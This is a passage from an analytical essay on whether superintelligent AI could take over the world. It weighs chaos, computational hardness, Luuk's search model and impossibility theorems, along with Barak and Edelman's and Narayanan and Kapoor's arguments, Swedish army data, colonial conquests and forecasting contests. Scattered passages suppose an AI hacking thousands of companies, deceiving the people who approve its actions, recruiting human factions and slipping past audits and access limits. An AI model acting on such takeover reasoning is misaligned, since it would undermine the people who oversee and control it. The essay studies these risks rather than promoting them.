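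The models haven't broken the two-week limit, though. Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured how long forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed skilful, meaning that predicted and actual departures from normal had a correlation above 0.6. Forecasts from one model they trained met that standard for 9.1 days, and those from Huawei's Pangu-Weather met it for 9.3 days.

The models also lack the butterfly effect. When researchers slightly change the starting conditions of a physics-based simulation, the resulting difference grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models it grows slowly, and at the same rate however small the change was. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models are accurate for the same reason they lack the butterfly effect. The training data are too coarse to include the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn how those motions usually affect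 large weather systems without tracking them or inheriting their errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues checked this by running Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24. The model then showed something closer to the butterfly effect, and its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, down from 9.3. Shorter steps also give errors more chances to accumulate, so this test alone isn't conclusive. But the same thing happened in a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where the researchers could include or leave out the small scales. There, models trained on complete data forecast the large scales about seven times worse than models trained on coarse data. This is evidence against the view, common among complexity critics, that nobody can predict a complex system without capturing all its parts.

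Other researchers are more concerned that AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and concluded that future ones need better physical constraints to predict extreme events reliably.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports skilful forecasts at least 33 days ahead, well past the two-week limit. These were hindcasts, or forecasts of past weather, and the study used machine learning to adjust their starting conditions based on how that weather turned out. The result shows that some starting conditions lead to accurate month-long forecasts, but a forecaster working today has no way of knowing which ones. And if AI models understate how fast small errors grow, a month of accuracy inside such a model may be weak evidence about the real atmosphere. So far AI has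 produced better forecasts with less computing inside the two-week window, but it hasn't given anyone a dependable way to forecast daily weather beyond it.

### Planning without long forecasts

Short prediction horizons don't make planning impossible. People face the same storms and markets that an AI would, and they still run airlines and win wars. A critic who cites a limit on prediction also has to show that people are already close to it, leaving a cleverer planner little room to improve. This is hard to believe about the whole world, because it implies that science and engineering are almost finished. It is more plausible for particular fields such as politics, where forecasting contests provide some evidence.

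Planners also don't need most of the details that chaos makes unpredictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Singapore on a given afternoon six weeks from now, but the average conditions that week are partly predictable. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that AI weather models get worse after two weeks largely because developers train them to predict fine details that are unpredictable and that few people need. Their model forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matches the main European physics-based system and beats it on several measures at five to six weeks.

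The same is true of road traffic. In Braess's paradox, adding a road to a network makes everyone's journey slower, because drivers who each choose their own quickest route crowd the same links. Xu and colleagues point out that planners who understand this can work out which roads to close without forecasting any individual driver's journey. Similarly, an AI that tried to break into ten thousand companies could plan around the share of attempts that succeed without knowing which ones they would be.

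Averages can also be unreliable for planning. AI Impacts warns that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so last year's averages are a poor guide to next year's. That would make historical records less useful both to an AI and to the people defending against it.

### Steering chaos with small corrections

Feedback control overcomes the prediction horizon in a different way. Suppose a magnet under the same pinball table can nudge the ball after each bounce. A camera measures the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre. After one bounce the error has grown to half a millimetre, so the camera measures again and the magnet brings the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The error never exceeds half a millimetre, so the ball can keep bouncing between the bumpers for as long as the power stays on.

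To get a thousand bounces from a single launch with no corrections, the player would have to know the ball's starting path to about 700 decimal places of a metre. When the magnet corrects the ball's path along the way, a camera that most engineers would consider ordinary is precise enough.

The corrections must be frequent enough. If the magnet acts only after every third bounce, the error reaches 12.5 mm, which is still less than the bumper's radius. After a fourth bounce it would be 62.5 mm, and the ball would be lost. The controller can therefore leave the ball alone for at most about 3.3 bounces, the horizon the formula gives for that camera. The prediction horizon thus limits the time between corrections rather than the length of the game. More frequent corrections can also make up for cruder measurements or weaker nudges.

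The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that the nudges can be very small. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating pattern, but it keeps passing close to patterns that it would repeat if nothing disturbed it. These patterns are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method has four steps:

1. Watch the system and pick out one of its unstable patterns.
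2. Measure how quickly the system drifts away from that pattern, and how a small change to some setting shifts it.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the pattern by itself.
4. Change the setting by just enough to cancel the drift, and do this again on every cycle.

In a simple model of an animal population, next year's population is rx(1 − x), where x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one and r is a growth rate that a gamekeeper can adjust slightly. At r = 3.9 the population fluctuates chaotically. It could in principle stay at x = 0.744 forever, but any small deviation from that level nearly doubles each year and changes sign. If the population is 0.005 too high this year, it will be about 0.0095 too low next year. Raising r by 0.05 (1.3%) for that one year adds back almost exactly that amount. The gamekeeper has to wait for the population to come near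 0.744, but can then hold it there with tiny adjustments.

Chaos helps the gamekeeper in this example, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small interventions. The gamekeeper doesn't need a model of the population's distant future, and can learn everything the method requires from past observations.

Xu and colleagues might object that prediction connects explaining a system to intervening in it, and that interventions based on a theory with poor forecasts will probably fail. They would be right about short forecasts. Whoever controls the magnet has to know which way a nudge will send the ball, and the gamekeeper has to know roughly what next year's population will be, but neither needs a longer forecast.

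A better objection is that governments and companies, unlike pinballs and populations, have plans of their own and make corrections too. They can undo an AI's interventions, change their passwords or cut off its access, and if they lock it out, the systems it was steering will soon drift away from where it was holding them. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can influence a little by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. Software can observe and respond much faster than a committee, so it would get to make more corrections, but we can't tell from chaos theory which side would win.

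### Problems too hard to solve exactly

Chaos concerns what planners can't know. Computational hardness concerns what they can't work out even when they know everything relevant.

A delivery driver who has to visit 29 addresses and return home has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. A computer that checked a billion routes every second would need about 140 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods are much faster, but nobody has found one that is guaranteed to find the shortest route quickly for every map.

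Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a route shorter than 100 km?" is in NP because anyone shown such a route can add up its distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Scheduling, packing and many kinds of logistics are NP-hard, and a takeover plan would presumably involve a lot of logistics.

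This does limit what more computing power can do. As in the pinball example, a huge improvement in equipment brings only a small gain. If the time needed doubles with each extra item in a plan, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items.

But NP-hardness is about guaranteed, exact answers in the worst case, and real maps are rarely the worst case. In 2006, a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Most planners don't need the best answer anyway. A delivery company whose routes are 2% too long can still put its rivals out of business. When no detour is shorter than the direct road, a fast method developed in the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the best one, and in practice fast methods usually come much closer.

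Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines someone using the hardness argument to claim that Hitler could not have conquered the world, because supplying an army in North America would have meant solving NP-hard problems efficiently. Nobody would find this convincing, since a conqueror's supply lines have to work but don't have to be optimal, and the opponents' supply lines aren't optimal either.

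Approximation also has limits, and AI has recently helped to establish them. One common problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible score. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture means that no fast method can guarantee more, provided that NP-hard problems are as hard as most experts believe. This supports the idea of a ceiling, but the ceiling applies to people as well as machines, and only to worst-case guarantees.

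Other supposed limits may be less solid than they looked. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how steeply the time needed to solve certain logic problems must rise as the problems get larger. A refutation would mean that some NP-hard problems are less hard than researchers had assumed, though it would not make them easy. This matters for arguments that treat today's estimates of difficulty as permanent.

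Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that superintelligent AI would face many limits, including the speed of light, imprecise measurements, computational hardness and the halting problem. They still think such limits are little help in predicting whether AI could achieve any particular thing, such as curing ageing. One limit on their list, however, does not depend on worst cases. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time, so greater intelligence doesn't shorten the wait for their results.

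### A model in which intelligence only saves wasted tests

Luuk (2026) builds a mathematical model on this idea in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A researcher tests hypotheses one at a time from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. The researcher's intelligence, β, is the probability of picking the best hypothesis available rather than one at random. The chance that the next test is productive is therefore β + (1 − β)r. Each test takes the same time whoever runs it, so a more intelligent researcher progresses faster only by wasting fewer tests.

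The speed-up M from one level of intelligence to a higher one is the ratio of those chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and r is the share of hypotheses that are productive. If r is one half, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast, because even random guesses often succeed. If r is one in a hundred, it is 8.3 times as fast. As r approaches zero, the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

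Luuk then ran 3,000 simulations of a richer version, in which some discoveries depend on earlier ones and the value of one discovery can depend on others. A test takes one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In some runs, mandatory approvals delay ten of the most important steps. The table shows the average time to make all the discoveries within reach.

| Setting | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect choice (β = 1) | Speed-up, 0.1 to 0.9 |
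|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no added dud ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, few facts known | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, few facts known | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to invent world-changing technology within days. Intelligence gives a large speed-up only when most ideas fail, as in difficult research. But in the physical world each test is slow, and even a system that chose ideas perfectly would need 902 units of time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, after building an enormous machine. Luuk concludes that governments should worry less about how intelligent AI systems are and more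 about what they know and what people allow them to control.

The dilemma is a good argument against the fastest takeover stories if they depend on new physical inventions. The argument for a cap of nine is much weaker, because the cap follows directly from Luuk's choice of values for β. Nobody has measured an ordinary researcher's β. If it were 0.009, the cap would be 100. Luuk's own physical simulation without approvals had a speed-up of 55.

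In the model, intelligence also can't shorten a test. But much of scientific skill lies in designing experiments that are quicker or that settle several questions at once. Luuk replies that validating a new method also takes time, but concedes that better instruments could then make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. The simulation also omits knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Many copies of an AI could run tests in parallel. Luuk answers that some discoveries depend on earlier ones and that large programmes of experiments need permissions and resources, which people can refuse.

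The approvals work so well in the simulation partly because no searcher can bypass them. A real AI might deceive the person giving approval. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital settings, where tests are quick and an AI could act before anyone responds. AI's skill at finding software flaws is an advantage in those same settings.

The model also leaves out rivals, and including them would change how to interpret its results, because people have to wait for experiments too. In the physical setting without approvals, the superintelligent searcher finishes in about a ninth of the time the ordinary one needs. If each unit of time were a day, the superintelligent searcher would take under three years and the ordinary one 24. A country with a 21-year lead in weapons research would be very hard to resist, even though this is slower than the takeover within days that Luuk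 set out to refute.

### Proofs that nobody can guarantee safety

Some people who worry about superintelligence also use impossibility theorems. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) start from Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. They use it to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether running that program would harm people.

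Suppose someone has written a perfect harm-checker, which can correctly determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. Now take another program, T, and build a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so running the harm-checker on it would reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Therefore, a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

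Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and infer that nobody can contain it with certainty. They add that no program could reliably decide whether another program is superintelligent, by Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result.

The theorem is correct, but it has the same gap as the hardness argument against takeover. It applies only to a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program, which engineers don't need. The theorem allows them to use a cautious checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program safe, though it will reject many harmless programs. They can also restrict themselves to programs simple enough to verify, as they already do in some safety-critical software, such as train scheduling.

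Alfonseca and colleagues respond that an AI restricted in this way couldn't help with problems as hard as epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what useful AI requires, not part of the proof. An intermediate option is to leave the AI unrestricted and verify a simple gate around it, such as one that allows only yes-or-no answers. Engineers could prove that the gate works, but not that following the AI's answers would be wise.

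The same kind of mathematics applies to an AI planning a takeover. Ganguly argues that no reasoning system can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate. The argument is only a sketch, and a system could still make a fair estimate of that limit by comparing old forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do. But it suggests that the AI could not always be sure when its plan extended further than it could predict.

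Worst-case theorems are therefore the biggest problem for whoever needs a guarantee. Critics can't use them to show that takeover is impossible, since an AI wouldn't need an optimal plan or a perfect forecast, only a plan good enough to beat its actual opponents. Nor can proponents use them to show that an unsafe AI is inevitable, since developers could choose to build only systems they know how to check. Developers who instead build systems too complicated to verify will have to rely on testing and monitoring, which can miss things. An AI that expected people to shut it down after one failed attempt would have a similar problem, because it would want to be nearly certain of success before it tried. In a chaotic world, it might have to wait a long time for that certainty or take the risk.

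## Whether more intelligence brings more power in human organisations

A planner with a short prediction horizon and an imperfect plan can still beat rivals who plan worse. Premise 2 therefore depends on how much extra intelligence helps where people hold power, mostly in companies, armies and governments. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that it helps less there than in most other kinds of work. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that some future system will far outperform everyone alive today across many fields.

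### Short-term AI and long-term AI

Barak and Edelman sort both jobs and AI systems by when anyone can judge the work. They call work short-term if an expert can judge it as soon as it is ready, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A ten-year company plan is long-term because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out, and taking over the world would be long-term too. Short-term systems can still act in the world, for instance by driving cars or trading shares. One reader of the essay objected that good science is also often long-term. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a route to the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

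According to Barak and Edelman, people could lose control only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Critics of the takeover argument say that a hostile AI that plans for years would face people who use short-term AI to write secure software, find flaws in networks and watch other AI systems. If those people, with that help, are about as capable as the hostile AI, it has no decisive advantage, however far it surpasses an unaided person.

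Barak and Edelman mainly argue that processing information helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. Past the prediction horizon, the most intelligent forecaster does no better than someone who assumes an average year. They think engineering, medicine and law fall within the range where skill helps, but that many decisions by leaders of large companies and countries fall outside it.

They also expect long-term AI to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from rewards. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, and the reward comes only when the task is finished. A task of 100 steps then succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system would hardly ever get a reward to learn from. It also couldn't rerun a real merger from the same starting point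 to try a different decision, as a chess program can with a position.

Developers can avoid some of this by rewarding progress along the way, or by training a system on short tasks and then using it on long ones. Barak and Edelman expect the second, but doubt that such a system would acquire long-term goals of its own. A language model that predicts one word at a time could make its later predictions easy by writing "blah" over and over, though it would get a few bad scores at the start. Barak and Edelman say that GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately. But their argument is about premise 3, and premise 2 could be true even if they are right.

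### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI.

In the first company, the advisers simulate the effects of a decision and explain how it would improve something the executive can measure. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win market share. The human executive decides, sees what happens and can change course. Barak and Edelman argue that checking a plan is usually easier than finding it, much as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics although it took thousands of years to discover.

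The AI chief executive would therefore do better only if it found strategies that no adviser could explain. Barak and Edelman compare these to a chess program's queen sacrifice, whose only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to follow such a strategy blindly, and would see no benefit if it stopped partway. Barak and Edelman think that the real world is too unpredictable for this to work, and that sensible boards wouldn't agree to it anyway.

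This argument is convincing about grand strategy, but an AI chief executive could also be better at the job in more ordinary ways. It could read every report and answer every manager within seconds. Boards often can't follow a human executive's instincts, so they judge by results, and an AI could earn their trust in the same way after several good years. By then it might be running the company without ever having used brilliant strategy.

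### What the Swedish army measured

For evidence from real organisations, Barak and Edelman use data from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly every young man. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the test results of men born between 1951 and 1980 to the jobs they held in 2011. Most had taken the test at 18. It covered problem-solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability, and the army scored the results from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as perseverance, taking responsibility and coping with stress.

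The table shows how far the average man in each occupation stood above the average for all men, in standard deviations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average yearly pay (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.21 | 0.71 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 1.00 | 0.35 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.89 | 0.71 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1,926 |
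| Members of parliament | 0.68 | 0.76 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.58 | 0.65 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.37 | 0.47 | 676 |

Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower cognitive scores. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the kind of ability AI will excel at. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean, but leaders clearly don't.

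But in the same figures, cognitive scores rise with power within each career. Chief executives of large companies outscored those of small ones by almost half a standard deviation, and members of parliament outscored mayors, who outscored ordinary councillors. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by a gap 70% as large as the one between politicians and men in general. These patterns would be hard to explain if intelligence made no difference to who rises.

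Barak and Edelman reprint the cognitive scores and the pay but leave out the leadership scores, on which chief executives of large companies beat every other group in the table. Companies seem to select for several qualities at once, and few people are exceptional in all of them. AI Impacts makes this point about charisma. If more charismatic candidates tend to be slightly less intelligent, boards will hire executives who are less intelligent than doctors even if extra intelligence would still help. Medical schools choose students largely on academic results, so doctors' high cognitive scores may reflect how people get into medicine more than how much the work rewards intelligence.

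The best test of these explanations is *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, which used the same army records for 1.3 million men, including about 26,000 chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least 10 billion kronor in assets) scored above 83% of men in cognitive ability and above 92% in the personality traits the psychologists assessed, and was taller than 74%. He scored above 95% on a combination of all three, weighted by how well each predicts becoming a chief executive. About 17% of these executives were in the top 4% of men for cognitive ability.

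Yet for every large-company executive, more than 100 men with a better combination of traits than the median such executive were working in less senior management jobs. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. Success presumably also depends on things the army didn't measure, such as ambition, connections and luck. An AI system could have trouble acquiring some of these, especially connections.

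Pay is a poor measure of power. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied about 59,000 Swedish men and found that above €60,000 a year, average ability levels off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly below those just beneath them. The researchers concluded that extreme success owes more to family resources or luck than to ability (Fortune, 2023). This undermines the idea that the highest earners are the cleverest people, but it is weak evidence about who holds power. A Swedish mayor earns about two-thirds as much as the head of a medium-sized company, yet helps run a whole town's schools and elderly care. Dal Bó and colleagues report that Swedes commonly consider mayors more influential than ordinary members of parliament, who earn more.

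The biggest weakness in Barak and Edelman's inference is the narrow range of the data. The gap between doctors and executives is 0.37 standard deviations, or five to six IQ points. Everyone in the sample had a human brain and worked at human speed, so differences among them are a poor guide to what a far more intelligent system could do.

AI Impacts also replies that Barak and Edelman give reasons to expect a smaller advantage at long horizons, but no reason to expect one close to zero. How much a small advantage matters depends on how often it applies. Suppose unpredictability leaves the cleverer side with only a 52% chance of winning each of a series of independent, equally important decisions. That side wins the majority of 11 decisions about 55% of the time, but the majority of 10,000 decisions more than 99.9% of the time. The complexity objection is therefore a good one for a coup, which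 depends on a few big decisions, but much weaker for competition between companies, which involves a great many small ones.

### Power from tools and permission

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that people get their power from technology and knowledge. Modern people can change the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors could not do with much the same bodies and brains.

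Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control in two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems power, and then people lose control of those systems. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop the first step, so they try to make the second one safe by giving AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will work and would rather block the first step. They accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely, but want people to decide what each system can access. A company can give an AI only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically if it crosses a safety limit. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, which would remove two ways AI could get around these limits.

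Their distinction is useful because capability doesn't turn into power by itself. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the same point about politicians in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Donald Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and physicists do not run the world. But Patel is not entirely reassured. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, yet having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, without any single AI outthinking the world. Companies would then give AI systems power because it was profitable, so the first step in Narayanan and Kapoor's chain would happen with everyone's permission.

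Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will push the other way, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. That may hold for mistakes a company notices and pays for, but it is less reassuring about systems that perform well for years while the people around them lose the ability to do the work themselves. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, even though capability turns into power most directly in armies.

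The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that an AI could gain overwhelming power by thinking harder. He argues that extra reasoning soon stops helping in markets and societies because reliable information runs out. Billions of people built up the knowledge in AI's training data over thousands of years by acting on the world and seeing what happened. An AI would need instruments, experiments and human cooperation to add to that knowledge. Heylighen therefore expects people and AI to become more intelligent together as one network.

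Heylighen is probably right that an isolated AI would learn slowly, but an AI inside that network could learn from everything the network observes. He also argues that no AI could ever eliminate all obstacles to its goal, since these would include termites, lightning and every human being. His comparison with chess weakens this argument. He calculates that a game has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, far too many for any machine to examine, yet machines have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. Similarly, an AI seeking power would need to remove only the obstacles that could stop it.

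In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. All of these make society manageable by summarising it, and every summary leaves something out. A price omits most of what went into making a product, and a census category most of what matters about a person. An AI in charge of a government would depend on summaries too, and people would have reasons to distort them. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials manipulated the growth figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to manipulate AI-written reports about them too.

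They add that some decisions have no best answer for a cleverer machine to find. In the 1930s, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the whole economy and giving immediate help to people without jobs. Optimisation can show the trade-offs, but somebody still has to decide which goal matters more.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI would govern well, but rulers can govern badly without losing power. One of Farrell and Shalizi's own examples shows this. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops that people needed to eat, and more than 30 million people starved. The leaders had terrible information and remained in charge. An AI that badly misunderstood society might also do enormous damage and still be impossible to remove.

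Farrell and Shalizi also point out that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, but have replaced older ways of life and often ignore what particular people want. They mean this to correct stories about scheming machines, but it also describes how a gradual handover to AI could work without an AI chief executive or a hidden plan.

### Apes, moas and conquistadors

People who worry about takeover often reply with examples from history. Scott Aaronson's *Book Review*, which discusses Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, summarises one such argument, that a superhuman AI might destroy people as a by-product of pursuing something else, roughly as people destroyed the mammoths and the moas and now threaten gorillas.

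Of all the historical comparisons, the one with gorillas best supports the importance of intelligence, because people are much more intelligent than gorillas. Even so, a lone person without tools is no match for one. Barak and Edelman argue that the human ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the gap between one human mind and one chimpanzee mind. Newton achieved more than Archimedes, they say, because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work. Human dominance over other apes therefore owes a great deal to numbers and to technology that accumulated over many generations. But apes can't accumulate knowledge like this, partly because of their brains. A difference in intelligence made the human advantage possible, and culture then multiplied it. AI systems start with most of that culture in their training data.

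Moas were large flightless birds in New Zealand. Polynesian settlers arrived in about the thirteenth century, and the moas were gone within perhaps 200 years. The settlers were few and had no metal, but they had human intelligence and hunting methods that their ancestors had developed elsewhere. The birds bred slowly and had never met people. Nobody needed a long-term plan to exterminate them. Mammoths are a less clear case, because the climate was changing while people hunted them.

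The European conquests are a different kind of example, because the two sides were equally intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Their steel, horses and guns would not have been enough on their own. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other rivals of the Aztecs did most of the fighting, and smallpox devastated the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, before the final siege. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor, whose empire had just come through an epidemic and a civil war. In India, the British East India Company fought largely with Indian soldiers.

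Where disease favoured the defenders, conquest took much longer. Malaria and yellow fever helped keep European armies out of most of Africa's interior until the late nineteenth century, when the invaders had quinine, steamboats and machine guns. But modern weapons also helped defenders who had them. Ethiopia bought rifles and artillery, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

None of these conquests shows that superior intelligence brings power. Allies and disease probably mattered most in Mexico, and technology mattered most in the later conquest of Africa. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from tools and institutions, and Adwa supports their hope that defenders can use the same tools.

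The conquests are still worrying, because they show that one side can win overwhelmingly without being any cleverer. Cortés had no reliable long-range plan. The Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of his men, but he regrouped, found more allies and came back. An AI could also look for human factions that expected to gain from helping it. But it would be more vulnerable than Cortés in one way, because its computers sit in buildings that people own and can disconnect. The Aztecs couldn't reach Spain or Cuba, where his supplies and reinforcements came from.

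### Who does the work in "humans plus AI"

Barak and Edelman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, compare AI with people who have AI, rather than with people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, objects that this is true by definition, because whenever AI improves, so does the team of human and AI, and the human gets credit for the machine's work.

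After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people and computers played as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that these teams could beat the strongest computer. According to the reply, the human was contributing nothing by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the human in a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. In response, the reply cites mathematical proofs and the prediction of protein structures, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The proofs of autumn 2026 strengthen that response, because human mathematicians had worked on some of those problems for decades.

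Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require the human to add skill, however. A taxi passenger chooses the destination without helping to drive. The risk of takeover depends on whether people can tell what the AI is working towards and can stop using it. Similarly, the human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's first company can stay in charge while contributing little skill, provided the AI advisers are honest and the executive can check their explanations. If the advisers are copies of the model that runs the rival company, or if the executive has stopped checking, the two companies may differ only in who is nominally in charge.

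Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem. They say that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, approval usually becomes a formality, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring and limits on access, which let the AI do most of its work without asking. Those safeguards have to catch the rare decision that matters among thousands, even as the AI becomes better at the job than the people who designed the safeguards.

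## Forecasting contests between AI and people

Contests can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that irreducible error is high in this field, as in persuasion, and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They expect this to hold especially for people working in teams with simple automated tools. If they are right, an AI that planned to seize power would not forecast political events much better than its opponents.

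Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is a little vague because, as they say, it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. An AI that won only because it was better calibrated might not count against the prediction.

### How contests score forecasts

Most contests score forecasts with the Brier score or something like it. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a president will win re-election and a 30% chance that two countries will agree a ceasefire this month. The president wins and there is no ceasefire. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and their average, 0.065, is the forecaster's Brier score. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

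Even the best possible forecaster will usually score above zero. If an event has a chance p of happening, given everything anyone could find out in advance, a forecaster who says f can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The p(1 − p) part is the irreducible error, and the (f − p)² part is the forecaster's own error. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% can expect 0.22. That difference is tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single question, where a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. So a contest needs many questions to separate good forecasters from very good ones.

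A forecasting contest can show which forecaster is better, but not how far the winner is from the best possible accuracy. Measuring that gap would require knowing each event's true probability, which nobody can observe because each event has only one outcome.

### Older evidence for a low ceiling

Before language models could forecast, critics could point to studies in which sophisticated methods barely beat simple ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

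The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. This is good evidence that sophisticated methods can't extract much more from a survey of this kind, but the limit may come from the survey data. Every team had the same questionnaire answers and could train its model on only half the families. A system that could read a family's messages would have different information, so its accuracy might have a different limit.

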